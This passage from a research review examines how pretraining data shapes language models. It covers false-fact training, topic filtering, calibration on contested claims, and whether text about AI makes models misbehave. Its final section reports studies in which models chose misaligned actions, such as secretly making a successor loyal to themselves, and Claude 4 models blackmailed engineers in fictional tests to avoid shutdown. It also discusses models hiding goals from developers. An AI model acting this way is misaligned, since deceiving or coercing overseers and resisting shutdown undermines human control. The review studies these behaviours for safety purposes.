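People also use models for tasks that depend on facts they never ask about directly. Besides the bushfire experiments, Tian and Rizoiu built a game to test whether a model's answer to a direct question predicts what it does in such a task. They trained eight models on false statements about capitals, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each chosen country, and trained matching controls on the true capitals.

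In the game, a simple program has to pick a country's capital from eight cards. It asks the model seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether the capital is among four of the cities, and picks the card that best fits the answers. The program never changes, so its choice can change only if the model's answers do. The table gives results for four of the models.

| Model | False capital preferred when asked directly | False card picked: control → false training | Correct card picked: control → false training |
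|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Kimi Linear 48B | 95.8% | 2.6% → 6.4% | 84.2% → 78.9% |

The models almost always preferred the false capital when asked directly, yet the program seldom picked it. This is partly because the game is designed to tolerate a wrong answer, so the false card can beat the true one only if at least two of the seven answers favour it. That does not explain the whole gap, because even on single questions that separated the two capitals, the smallest model favoured the false side only 42% of the time, compared with 27–29% for its controls.

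Training on the falsehood also caused mistakes that did not involve the false capital. Gemma's accuracy fell by 26 points, but it chose the false card only 10 points more often. When some answers fit the true capital and others fit the false one, the program can end up with a third city. A developer who counted only repetitions of the falsehood would miss these errors.

A model that answered a direct question correctly could still make the wrong decision. After training on 500 false statements per country, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases when asked directly. Those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which false training changed a correct choice to the false capital. In these cases, the training had greatly reduced the model's preference for the true capital without reversing it.

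Later training on true statements did not always undo the effects of training on false ones. In one study, models were first trained on false statements about capitals in place of the true ones. After correction, they preferred the true capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons. But in a game where a program picked a capital based on the models' answers to questions, it picked the true one only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Models that received the same correction but no false training reached 88.4%. The program rarely picked the false capital, so the models had lost the ability to answer the game's questions reliably rather than still relying on the false statements.

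The result was much better when false statements had appeared beside true ones, which is closer to a mixed document. Accuracy in the game was 88.8% before correction and 82.7% after it, and some runs trained on false statements did better than their controls. True statements in the original training may therefore make a falsehood less damaging and easier to correct. However, the correction experiments used one small model and few runs, and facts about capitals are much simpler than research findings.

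### What a model loses when pages go

The best evidence on removing text comes from attempts to keep dangerous knowledge out of models. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A small classifier scored every document, and the researchers pretrained pairs of models with and without the high-scoring documents. They drew the filtered data from a larger pool so that both models in a pair trained on the same number of documents.

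Filtering reduced accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the researchers compared how far each model beat that:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 = 0.67

The fall of 2.9 points is a 33% reduction in measurable knowledge. Two-thirds remained, so even a filter aimed at a whole subject can leave much of that knowledge intact.

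At the threshold the researchers chose, no harmless ability fell significantly. When they made the filter too strict, the model mainly lost ability in ordinary chemistry and biology, the harmless subjects closest to the filter's target. A prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate classifier on synthetic test documents, but adding it as a second check slightly increased the model's hazardous knowledge. Rathi and Radford's document classifier also scored well without being a good filter.

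In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed far more text. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and tried to keep out knowledge related to biological weapons. The strict version of their filter dropped every document with at least two terms from a list, which removed 8.4% of pretraining documents and 9.4% of midtraining documents. The filtered models resisted relearning this knowledge through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. The researchers saw no damage to unrelated abilities.

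These results are encouraging about general ability, but O'Brien and colleagues wanted the model not to know the subject of the pages they removed, whereas a developer who drops mixed AI safety pages wants the model to know it well. A model could keep its unrelated abilities and still lack every accurate finding on the dropped pages.

In another way, filtering by subject probably overstates the cost. It removes nearly every page on a topic, whereas a filter for mixed documents would leave the fully accurate pages. The loss then depends on how many of those remain. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, provide a way to estimate it. They left a chosen share of the relevant tokens out of the loss and measured the effect on skills such as responding to check in chess and on knowledge of countries' capitals. They express performance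 as odds, p / (1 − p), where p is the probability of a correct response. If a share f of the examples remains, then

odds = f × (odds with all the examples) + (1 − f) × (odds with none)

for models that predict the rest of the text equally well. For capitals, in models with 7 billion parameters that kept 30% of the examples, the formula came much closer than an estimate based on f alone. Several other skills needed an adjusted version. Dropping whole chess games had 78–87% of the effect of masking the equivalent share of moves.

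The table applies the formula to a hypothetical fact that a model gets right 80% of the time when all the pages remain. The middle column assumes that, with all those pages removed, the model would still get the fact right 20% of the time because of related text. The last column assumes that related text doesn't help.

| Pages about the fact that remain | Correct, with help from related text | Correct, without help |
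|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 68% | 67% |
| 10% | 38% | 29% |
| None | 20% | 0% |

Removing half the pages on a subject has little effect on what a model learns about it, but removing nine-tenths has a large effect. For a well-covered subject, a developer could drop many mixed pages and still leave plenty of accurate ones. A recent experimental result, such as a figure of 31%, may appear on only a handful of pages, and if most of those contain some other error, a strict filter could remove almost all of them. Related text would not help much, because nobody can deduce the result from general knowledge. Rathi and Radford similarly point out that removing whole documents also removes harmless text, and that this loss matters most when data is scarce.

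The loss of knowledge from filtering need not be permanent. When Marosi and Antal restored examples missing from chess models' training data, the models learned the skill with less than 1% of the tokens they would have needed from scratch, or up to 7.5% counting the steps needed to restart training. An arbitrary rule of equal difficulty that did not fit the game took 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens to learn as the real one. If facts behave similarly, a developer could drop a doubtful page, correct it and add it back later with little extra training. Isolated figures may be slower to relearn, since the chess models had already learned much of what they needed from other positions.

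The effects of filtering also depend on whether the model can search. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt. An assistant with a search tool could likewise read an accurate finding that its training data lacked, but it could also find the page that was filtered out and repeat its error.

### A test for mixed documents

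A developer could settle much of this by pretraining several models on collections that differ only in how they treat the mixed pages.

| Training collection | Reason to include it |
|---|---|
| All mixed pages kept | Shows what the model learns without treatment |
| Mixed pages dropped | Shows the combined effect of losing true and false statements |
| False sentences corrected | Shows the benefit of accurate text without the loss of pages |
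| Mixed pages kept, but as many accurate pages on the same subject dropped | Shows the effect of having fewer pages on the subject |

Each collection should contain the same number of tokens, with general web text replacing anything removed. The developer should train at least two models on each collection with different random seeds, because even models trained on identical text will disagree on some questions.

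Testing on small models could reduce the cost. Marosi and Antal used results from models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters to predict how missing examples would delay the learning of six skills in 7-billion-parameter models, and the predictions were close. Nobody has shown that this works for false claims, so the developer should confirm the small-model result with at least one larger model.

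The direct questions should cover both the true and the false claims on the mixed pages, in several wordings that do not appear in the training text. The developer can sort each answer into one of Wu and colleagues' four groups: correct, false, both or neither. If several wrong figures are in circulation, the developer should add up their probabilities, as Krestnikov did. Otherwise, the model could appear to prefer the truth when it does not.

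The test needs many claims to detect a small difference between models. With accuracy near 50%, two models have to differ by about 4.4 percentage points on 1,000 independent questions, or about 25 points on 30, for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. Different wordings of one question do not count as independent. Asking both models the same questions makes the comparison somewhat more sensitive.

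Indirect questions should require the model to use a fact without stating it. For example, a laboratory might plan to adopt filtering only if it brings the misalignment rate below 20% in the experiment by Tice and colleagues. A model that has learned the 31% figure should advise against filtering, and one that has learned 9% should advise in favour. Tian and Rizoiu used similar thresholds in their bushfire study. As training continued, models that had read the false posts went from giving the false figure of 183 in 22 of 48 replies to giving it in 3, but their wrong decisions rose from 78 of 96 to 86. Models trained on neutral text also made 68 wrong decisions, so the developer would need a control here too.

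To find out what knowledge a model loses when the pages are dropped, the developer should also test it on other accurate statements from those pages and on AI safety findings that appear elsewhere. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) is a useful example. It removed biology from a model's training text and tested the model separately on biology, on related subjects such as medicine and chemistry, and on general knowledge such as history. For mixed AI safety pages, the related subjects might be machine learning and computer security.

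The plan should include general benchmarks to check for broader damage, with scores reported by subject. In one of Tian and Rizoiu's comparisons, a model trained on false capitals scored 0.46 points higher overall than a version with only instruction training, but 16 points lower on global facts and 15 points lower on abstract algebra.

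## Effects on confidence about contested claims

A developer can check a model's answer about the filtering experiment against the published figure of 31%. But the invented page also says that laboratories should delete all discussion of AI risk, and no publication settles that. A model can still mishandle that claim, for instance by presenting one side's view as established. To test for this, the developer needs a measure of the model's confidence and something to compare it with.

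### Calibration scores

A model is perfectly calibrated if, at every level of confidence, the share of its answers that are correct equals that confidence. The usual measure of how far a model falls short is expected calibration error (ECE). Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SupportCal*, compute it by sorting answers into ten bins by confidence:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

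Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, and the last two terms are the bin's share of correct answers and its average confidence. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and gets 80% of them right, then gives 40 at 60% confidence and gets 65% right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, or 8 percentage points. Its average confidence exceeds its accuracy by only 4 points, because its underconfidence in the second bin partly offsets its overconfidence in the first.

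The Brier score does not need bins:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (p_i − y_i)²

where p_i is the probability the model gives to claim i, and y_i is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower is better. Unlike ECE, it also rewards a model for telling true claims from false ones. If half the claims in a test are true, a model that gives every claim 50% has an ECE of zero but a Brier score of 0.25.

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models and found that they stated 88% confidence on average but were right 79% of the time. Overconfidence was worst on hard questions. In one test, the models guessed a person's age at death and estimated the chance that the guess was within a given number of years. For a one-year margin, their average estimate was 34.2%, but the true chance was 9.6%. For a 20-year margin, they were underconfident,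 estimating 80.5% when the true chance was 92.0%. The true chances came from US life tables, so the researchers could score the answers without knowing when anyone died.

### Scoring without an agreed answer

Nobody has a table of correct probabilities for AI safety disputes. For example, people disagree about whether developers should release the weights of their most capable models for anyone to download. Supporters argue that open weights let outside researchers find flaws and stop a few companies from controlling the technology. Opponents argue that nobody can recall a released model and that users can remove its safeguards with further training. The two sides disagree partly about how likely serious misuse is and partly about how much openness is worth, which is a value judgment and has no correct probability.

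When a tester labels a contested claim true or false, the Brier score rewards certainty in the tester's opinion. If the tester labels "open release does more harm than good" as true, a model that gives the claim 70% scores 0.09, and a model that gives it 100% gets a perfect 0. If the tester labels it false, a model that gives it 0% gets the perfect score.

The tester could instead ask the model what share of experts hold each view and compare the answer with a survey, though the survey's results depend on who took it. People who expect AI to cause a disaster are probably more likely to go into AI safety, so a survey of that field could differ from one of machine learning researchers in general. Even if the survey is representative, a claim that 70% of experts accept is not necessarily 70% likely.

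Forecasts can help with disputes about what will happen. Researchers disagree, for example, about whether capable models will come to hide goals of their own from developers. Those who expect it argue that a model with such a goal would have a reason to behave well in tests, so training could reward the concealment. Sceptics reply that training gives models little reason to form lasting goals, and that demonstrations often use scenarios designed to provoke deception. The general claim can't be scored yet, but a tester could score narrower forecasts, such as whether developers will report a particular kind of deception in a released model by a set date. The events must fall after the model's training data ends, or the model may have seen the outcomes in training. The tester also needs many forecasts, since one outcome can't show whether a 70% forecast was too high. Even then, the questions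 that resolve soonest may reveal little about the long-term dispute.

The third option is to check whether the model reports the disagreement at all. *ConflictScore* (2026) does this for models that answer from a set of documents, by looking for overconfident claims where the documents conflict. A claim counts as conflicting if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. One inaccurate document could therefore make a settled finding look disputed, so the tester has to choose the documents carefully. The rule also doesn't account for how strong the evidence is on each side.

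### A filter that keeps more of one side

In a hypothetical dataset, 70 pages assert a contested claim and 30 dispute it. A quality filter keeps 90% of the pages that assert the claim but only 30% of those that dispute it, perhaps because the first are tidy explainers and the second are forum threads.

| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Pages asserting the claim | 70 | 63 |
| Pages disputing it | 30 | 9 |
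| Share asserting it | 70% | 87.5% |
| Expected Brier score, if 70% is the right confidence | 0.210 | 0.241 |

The last row assumes that the model's confidence p equals the share of pages asserting the claim. If q is the right confidence, then

expected Brier score = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term, 0.210, is uncertainty that no model can avoid. The second is the penalty for wrong confidence, which is zero before filtering and 0.175², or about 0.031, after.

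The size of the shift depends on the ratio between the two retention rates. The filter keeps pages that assert the claim at three times the rate of pages that dispute it, so the ratio of asserting to disputing pages rises from 7:3 to 7:1. A much stricter filter that kept 8% of both groups would leave the share of asserting pages at 70%.

However, page counts don't measure the strength of evidence, so 70% may have been the wrong confidence to begin with. The seventy pages might all repeat one blog post while the thirty report independent experiments, or the reverse. If the right confidence were 90%, the same filter would improve the expected score from 0.130 to 0.091. The filter helps whenever the right confidence is above 78.75%, the midpoint between the shares before and after filtering. Restoring the original balance therefore undoes the filter's effect but doesn't show that the model's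 confidence is right.

### How closely models follow the balance of pages

Training loss gives a reason to expect a model's confidence in a claim to follow the share of pages that make it. If a share f of pages complete a sentence one way and the rest complete it another way, and the model gives the first completion probability p, the average training loss is −f ln p − (1 − f) ln(1 − p), which is lowest when p = f. A model could therefore be well calibrated about what web pages say but still be badly calibrated about whether it is true.

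Real models do not favour claims in exact proportion to the number of pages that state them. In Krestnikov's mathematics experiments, when most of the text followed a false rule, the smallest model favoured that rule more often than its share of the text, though this measures how often the model preferred the false answer, not how confident it was. *Formality is Favored* (2024) found that models trained on conflicting biographies of invented people tended to learn the version in the more formal text. A filter that favours formal pages could thus strengthen an advantage those pages already have.

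The best evidence from real training data is about politics. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, compared the stances of documents and models on eight policy issues, such as migration and environmental protection. For each issue, they scored the documents as

stance = (supporting − opposing) / (supporting + opposing)

On this scale, the pages in the hypothetical example would move from 0.40 to 0.75. To score the models, the researchers used 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, with 72 versions of each statement and 30 answers per version. The correlation between the data's stances and the model's averaged 0.88. For the Olmo 3 base model and its pretraining data, it was already 0.92.

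This correlation does not show that changing the data would change the model by a matching amount. The estimates are also imprecise because they cover only eight issues. A high correlation means that models lean furthest on the issues where the documents do, which is possible even if the models are overconfident on every issue. In the comparison of datasets, all four pretraining collections leaned the same way on each issue, but the two least curated ones had significantly different strengths of stance on foreign policy and economic policy. Curation may change how one-sided a collection is without reversing its overall position, although these collections also differ in other ways.

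Pham and colleagues come closer to testing the removal of disagreement. Their model was more confident in its final layers when they trained it without the contradictory biographies, which is consistent with the hypothetical example. But a person's university is a matter of fact, and they did not test whether the model's confidence was appropriate with or without those biographies.

### What post-training does to calibration

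In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. By this measure, base models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. The researchers argue that a base model that was 70% confident on questions it got right only 60% of the time could reduce its loss by lowering those probabilities, so training should remove the mismatch. This works only if the model can predict which answer it will reach before it starts writing, and the models were poorly calibrated when they reasoned step by step first. Users rarely talk to a base model, and post-training can change its confidence considerably.

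Calibration also broke down after instruction training with reinforcement learning. The extent of the damage seems to depend on the training method. In one family of models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested, training on pairs of better and worse answers damaged calibration, while training on example answers did much less harm. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports the same difference in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on identical data with each method. Reinforcement learning also damaged that model's calibration.

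Post-training can make calibration much worse. On medical exam questions, Luo and colleagues measured an expected calibration error (ECE) of 20.6 points for the post-trained Qwen2.5 32B and 50.4 for Gemma 3 4B, compared with 3.8 for one of the base models. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) partly attributes the problem to benchmarks that give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, which makes guessing the better strategy.

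Developers can correct much of this miscalibration afterwards. Luo and colleagues divided a post-trained model's raw answer scores by a single number, chosen to bring its probabilities closer to its base model's. This reduced Gemma 3 4B's ECE to 2.9 points without changing which answer it preferred. The method requires no answer key, which makes it attractive for contested claims. But if the base model had learned 87.5% confidence from a filtered collection, the correction would move the assistant's confidence towards 87.5%, not 70%. To measure a pretraining filter's effect, developers should therefore test the base model as well as the finished assistant.

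### Counting hedges

Most answers express confidence in words, and people tend to read unhedged answers as certain, according to *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024). Michael and colleagues had to drop 54 model answers with hedges like "maybe" because their scoring rules did not cover them. Hedging tests measure answers like these, usually by counting words from a list.

In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked answers for hedge words to find subjects on which a model sounds too sure. They looked for topics on which more than 33% of GPT-4o mini's answers contained no hedge words. Gemini 3.5 Flash proposed contested topics and wrote the questions. Its instructions included the example of whether seed oils cause inflammation throughout the body.

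An automated search like this tries many topics, so some will look bad by chance. The researchers' method, DISCO, tests each topic in batches of 20 questions and converts each batch's p-value into a score:

E = κ × p^(κ − 1), with κ between 0 and 1

If κ is 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 gives a score of 5. Scores for the same topic multiply, so two such batches give 25. The final score a topic needs rises with the number of topics tried, which keeps the expected share of false discoveries to 10% or less.

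With 600 questions per run, DISCO returned 11.97 topics on average, and the researchers confirmed 11.69 of them by repeating the test with 100 new questions. Asking GPT-4o mini to describe its own habits returned 7.50 topics, of which they confirmed only 0.85. Testing a model is therefore a more reliable way to learn whether it hedges enough than asking it.

The 33% threshold is a judgement that assumes a well-calibrated model would hedge in at least 67% of answers on contested topics. The test also still depends on labels for which topics are contested, which Gemini supplied.

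Counting hedging words can also give a misleading measure of confidence. The list in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) includes "might", "could", "perhaps" and "unclear", so it would find a hedge in "Open weights could never be safe" but none in "Researchers disagree about open weights". Readers also interpret hedges differently. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) notes that "I believe the answer is apple" could reasonably mean 30% or 70% confidence. A model may also copy the hedging habits of a type of page. Zhou (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, found that in a popular pretraining dataset, expressions of uncertainty were associated with answers on question-and-answer sites, and expressions of certainty with questions.

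A test of hedging about AI safety should include settled questions as well as contested ones, because otherwise a model that hedged every answer would pass. The model should acknowledge the dispute over deleting discussion of AI risk, but it should state plainly that filtering reduced the misalignment rate to 31% in the experiment by Tice and colleagues.

### Whether to remove overconfident pages

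Pages that present a disputed view as settled give a model examples of unjustified certainty, which is a reason to remove them. People on both sides of the argument about AI risk write such pages, some claiming that advanced AI will certainly destroy humanity and others dismissing the idea as science fiction.

The main objection to removing overconfident pages is that they may not be evenly divided between the two sides. Suppose that 40 of the 70 pages asserting the claim in the hypothetical example are overconfident, but only 5 of the 30 disputing it are. Removing them leaves 30 asserting pages and 25 disputing ones, so the share asserting the claim falls from 70% to 55%. If 70% was the right confidence, the expected Brier score worsens to 0.234, nearly as bad as with the original filter. The removed pages may also contain good arguments that appear nowhere else, since a writer can have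 a good reason for a conclusion and still be too sure of it.

No published pretraining experiment seems to have varied the amount of hedging or disagreement about contested claims and then measured calibration on those claims. The nearest substitute is a finetuning experiment. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) trained Gemma 3 4B to state its confidence in answers to trivia questions. For each of 2,000 questions, Cacioli sampled ten answers and set the target confidence by how many were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The original plan kept only questions where the most common answer was correct, to avoid training the model on errors. This filter removed 893 questions, including nearly all the low-confidence examples.

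| Training | Answers with near-maximum confidence |
|---|---|
| None | 97.7% |
| With the filter | 98.4% |
| Without the filter | 49.8% |

Without the filter, the model learned to state either 95% or 5% confidence. It was right 77% of the time when it stated 95% and 22% of the time when it stated 5%, so its confidence was informative but still too extreme. Its accuracy also fell by 7.5 points, and Cacioli tried the unfiltered version only after the planned one had failed, so the result needs repeating. It still suggests a risk for web filters. Pages that discuss unsettled questions probably contain more claims that a checker can't confirm, and a filter that drops pages for unconfirmed claims could remove much of the text in which writers express doubt.

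Editing avoids some of these problems, since deleting "The matter is settled" from the invented page removes the false certainty and keeps the argument. If the developer has to remove whole pages, they can label a sample by the side each page supports and compare the two sides' retention rates before training. If the filter has kept 63 pages on one side and 9 on the other, using each of the 9 three times would restore the larger side's 70% share. The model would still train on only 9 distinct pages of opposing arguments instead of 30, so recovering some of the 21 dropped pages would be better.

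## Effects on how a model describes itself and acts as an AI

Claims about AI in pretraining text could affect a model's behavior as well as its answers, because the model is itself an AI. If the text often describes AI systems that deceive their developers, the model may learn that AIs behave this way and do the same. Tice and colleagues call this self-fulfilling misalignment. Text about well-behaved AI could have the opposite effect. Accurate text could have either effect too, since a true report of a model's misconduct still describes an AI misbehaving.

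### From text about AI to an AI's behaviour

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how this could happen. To predict a speech, a forum argument or a novel, a model has to represent the goals, knowledge and manner of the person or character speaking. The paper calls such a character a persona. The model learns many personas in pretraining, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant that answers users. The model also learns in post-training that the assistant is an AI, so it draws on what its training text contained about AIs, including portrayals of film villains such as the Terminator.

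Some odd behaviour fits this account. When researchers started a reply for Claude Opus 4 with words about hiding its secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips", a stock example in writing about dangerous AI. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training had encouraged that goal. Models also show traces of human personas. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

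A model can also learn a behaviour from descriptions of it, without seeing examples. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment by Berglund and colleagues, who trained a model on statements saying that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour its persona explains. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), one researcher has noted that the problem may become far worse once models classify themselves as superhuman AIs, because what they learn about such AIs in pretraining appears much more negative.

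A developer who wants to know whether AI discourse has affected a model needs to measure several outcomes separately.

| Outcome | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| True statements about itself | The model estimates how often it gives in when a user wrongly corrects it | Compare the estimate with its measured behaviour |
| The character it presents | The model says that it values honesty | Ask in many wordings and compare the answers |
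| The actions it chooses | The model reports a failed test or hides it | Give it the task and watch |

A model that describes itself well can still act badly. For example, it could claim to be honest and then falsify a log. Most of the evidence from pretraining concerns how models act, or at least which actions they pick from a list.

### The main pretraining experiment

Tice and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. They compared four versions. They trained one on unfiltered data and another on data with most AI discourse removed. They trained the other two on unfiltered data plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the tokens, in which AI systems faced a high-stakes choice. The AI systems acted badly in one version's documents and well in the other's.

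The filter was a blocklist. It removed any document containing certain terms, such as "OpenAI", "RLHF" or "Skynet", and any document that mentioned an intelligent machine alongside a negative word such as "dangerous" or "manipulates". The team wanted it to catch all 230 examples of misalignment discourse in a hand-labelled set while flagging less than 10% of the training data. It flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data. The team replaced the flagged documents with extra copies of the remaining ones.

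To test the models, the team had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on AI safety texts. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions, one aligned and one misaligned. In one question, an AI designing its successor can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts. The team wrote no documents for the other 1,503, which were based on a textbook, to see whether any effect would carry over to new situations.

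The table gives the misalignment rates of the base models, after a prompt telling them that they were an AI.

| Training data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| AI discourse filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, but adding positive documents helped far more, including on the textbook questions. The negative documents raised the rate only on the questions they had been written for. The team suggests that the positive documents worked so well because many of them describe an AI that considers a misaligned action, rejects it and explains why. The filtered model was trained on hardly any examples of an AI in a high-stakes situation, whether the AI behaved well or badly.

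Choosing at random would produce a rate of 50%, so the unfiltered model's 45% does not show a strong attraction to misconduct and may partly reflect confusion. That model also had the strongest tendency to favour an answer because of its position in the list. The team asked every question in both orders, so this bias pulls a model's score towards 50%. For most prompts, the models chose the first option between 40% and 60% of the time. If the filtered model had the same preferences but a position bias that made it pick the first option 60% of the time, it would score about 35%, so position bias could explain roughly 4 of the 14 points between the two models.

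Timing had a large effect. The base model's rate on the article questions was 67% when the team added the negative documents only during midtraining, 51% when they spread them throughout training, and 74% when they added them in a short extra stage at the end. For positive documents, the corresponding rates were 6% and 1%. Developers often repeat their favourite web pages in midtraining, so a page about AI may deserve closer inspection there than in the pretraining data.

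The team also tried rewriting public-domain fiction to include a kind AI character, such as a loyal companion for Huckleberry Finn. These stories were much less effective than documents about specific high-stakes choices, perhaps because most of a novel is about other things.

### After post-training

The team then post-trained all the models in the same way, first on 2.15 million example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. They tested the resulting models with different system prompts, which are standing instructions placed before a conversation. The table covers the article questions.

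| Training data | Answering instructions only | "You are an AI assistant" | "Helpful, honest, and harmless" assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 35% | 41% | 34% |
| AI discourse filtered out | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Negative documents, throughout | 27% | 27% | 21% |
| Negative documents, midtraining only | 45% | 47% | 42% |
| Positive documents, throughout | 13% | 12% | 9% |
| Positive documents, midtraining only | 24% | 20% | 14% |

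The differences shrank but did not disappear. Calling the unfiltered model an AI assistant raised its rate by 6 points, and by nearly 10 on the textbook questions, while the filtered model's rate rose by about 1 point on each set. This would make sense if the words "AI assistant" activated what the unfiltered model had learned from AI discourse. But the same words had no effect on the model trained on negative documents throughout, which should have shown the largest rise if this explanation were right.

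That model had the highest base rate of the four main models, yet after post-training it did better than both the unfiltered and the filtered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. They can't fully explain the pattern, since the model's rate had already begun to fall early in midtraining, while it was still being trained on negative documents. When a model was trained on negative documents only in midtraining, the harm lasted.

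Post-training made the model trained on positive documents slightly worse, from 9% to 13% without a special system prompt. The team attributes this to a mismatch between the two training stages, since the positive documents dealt with deception and power-seeking, while the safety examples in post-training mostly dealt with users asking for harmful help.

A model can reach a low rate without positive documents. Olmo 3 7B, a model of similar size that did not receive them, scored 15% with answering instructions only. It had far more pretraining and more complete post-training, so the comparison can't isolate what caused the low rate.

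The team also gave the models TRAIT, a personality test with 8,000 multiple-choice questions. In the base models, positive documents lowered the scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy compared with both the unfiltered data and the negative documents. (The paper's chart caption contradicts this and lists a model with negative documents as the lowest scorer.) The filtered model scored higher than the unfiltered one on these dark traits, probably because it had learned little about how an AI should behave and so answered closer to random. Ordinary traits such as extraversion hardly differed. Post-training removed most of the differences in dark traits, so the pretraining data affected the character the models presented less than it affected the actions they picked.

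General ability fell slightly when the team added documents of either kind. These are scores after post-training.

| Training data | MMLU (exam questions) | ARC Easy (school science) | PIQA (physical common sense) | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 53% | 85% | 66% | 49% |
| AI discourse filtered out | 53% | 83% | 65% | 48% |
| Negative documents, throughout | 51% | 80% | 54% | 46% |
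| Positive documents, throughout | 51% | 74% | 55% | 45% |
| Positive documents, midtraining only | 47% | 83% | 58% | 47% |

Negative and positive documents lowered the average score on the seven tests by similar amounts, so the cause is probably the extra synthetic text or the changed order of the data. Because none of the tests covers AI safety, the filtered model's nearly unchanged average is weak evidence of how much knowledge of the subject it lost.

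The effects seemed durable in one further test but not in another. Training the finished models on another 728 million tokens of Python and multiple-choice questions barely changed their misalignment rates. But when the team trained them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports recommendations, every model became broadly misaligned, including the one trained on positive documents.

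For a developer with mixed documents, the main limitation is that the blocklist filtered by subject, removing accurate research, false claims, fiction and news together. The drop from 45% to 31% therefore does not show what removing only the false claims would achieve. The questions were also far simpler than real work, with one turn and two options each, and the models were too weak for long tasks with tools. The team trained each model only once, at about $35,000 a run, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

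### Whether the effect reaches realistic behaviour

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes a test of the same synthetic documents on a stronger model, similar in size to o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy of the model on 230,000 positive documents, another on 230,000 negative ones, and a third on neither. They then trained all three to reason by rewarding them for solving problems in areas such as mathematics and coding, but gave them no safety training.

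On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the models ranked in the expected order, though with smaller differences. That order did not hold on more realistic tests. In chat, the models trained with positive and negative documents scored about the same on most tests, and both did at least as well as the third model. Positive documents gave better results than negative ones on a blackmail test, but worse results on a test of concern for human well-being. On agentic tasks, the three models' averages did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that documents about misalignment may simply make the topic more prominent to the model, whether the AI in them behaves well or badly.

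Anthropic had more success with different documents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. They concluded that safety training had mostly covered chat, so in unfamiliar agentic situations the models drew on what they had learned in pretraining about AIs in dramatic stories. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in a sabotage test when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude, which fits that explanation.

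Researchers trained models on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of the character and values it wants Claude to have) and on stories about AIs behaving admirably. With enough of this training data, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. Improvements from the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

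Showing the assistant's reasons in training data seems to matter as much as showing good conduct. Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant only avoided misconduct reduced misalignment in similar tests from 22% to 15%. When the transcripts also contained more explicit ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. This is consistent with the explanation Tice and colleagues give for their positive documents.

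The two companies' results are hard to compare because their models, documents and tests differed. The results may differ partly because Anthropic's documents described the character that its post-training later reinforced, whereas OpenAI trained on stories about various fictional AIs and then on mathematics and code.

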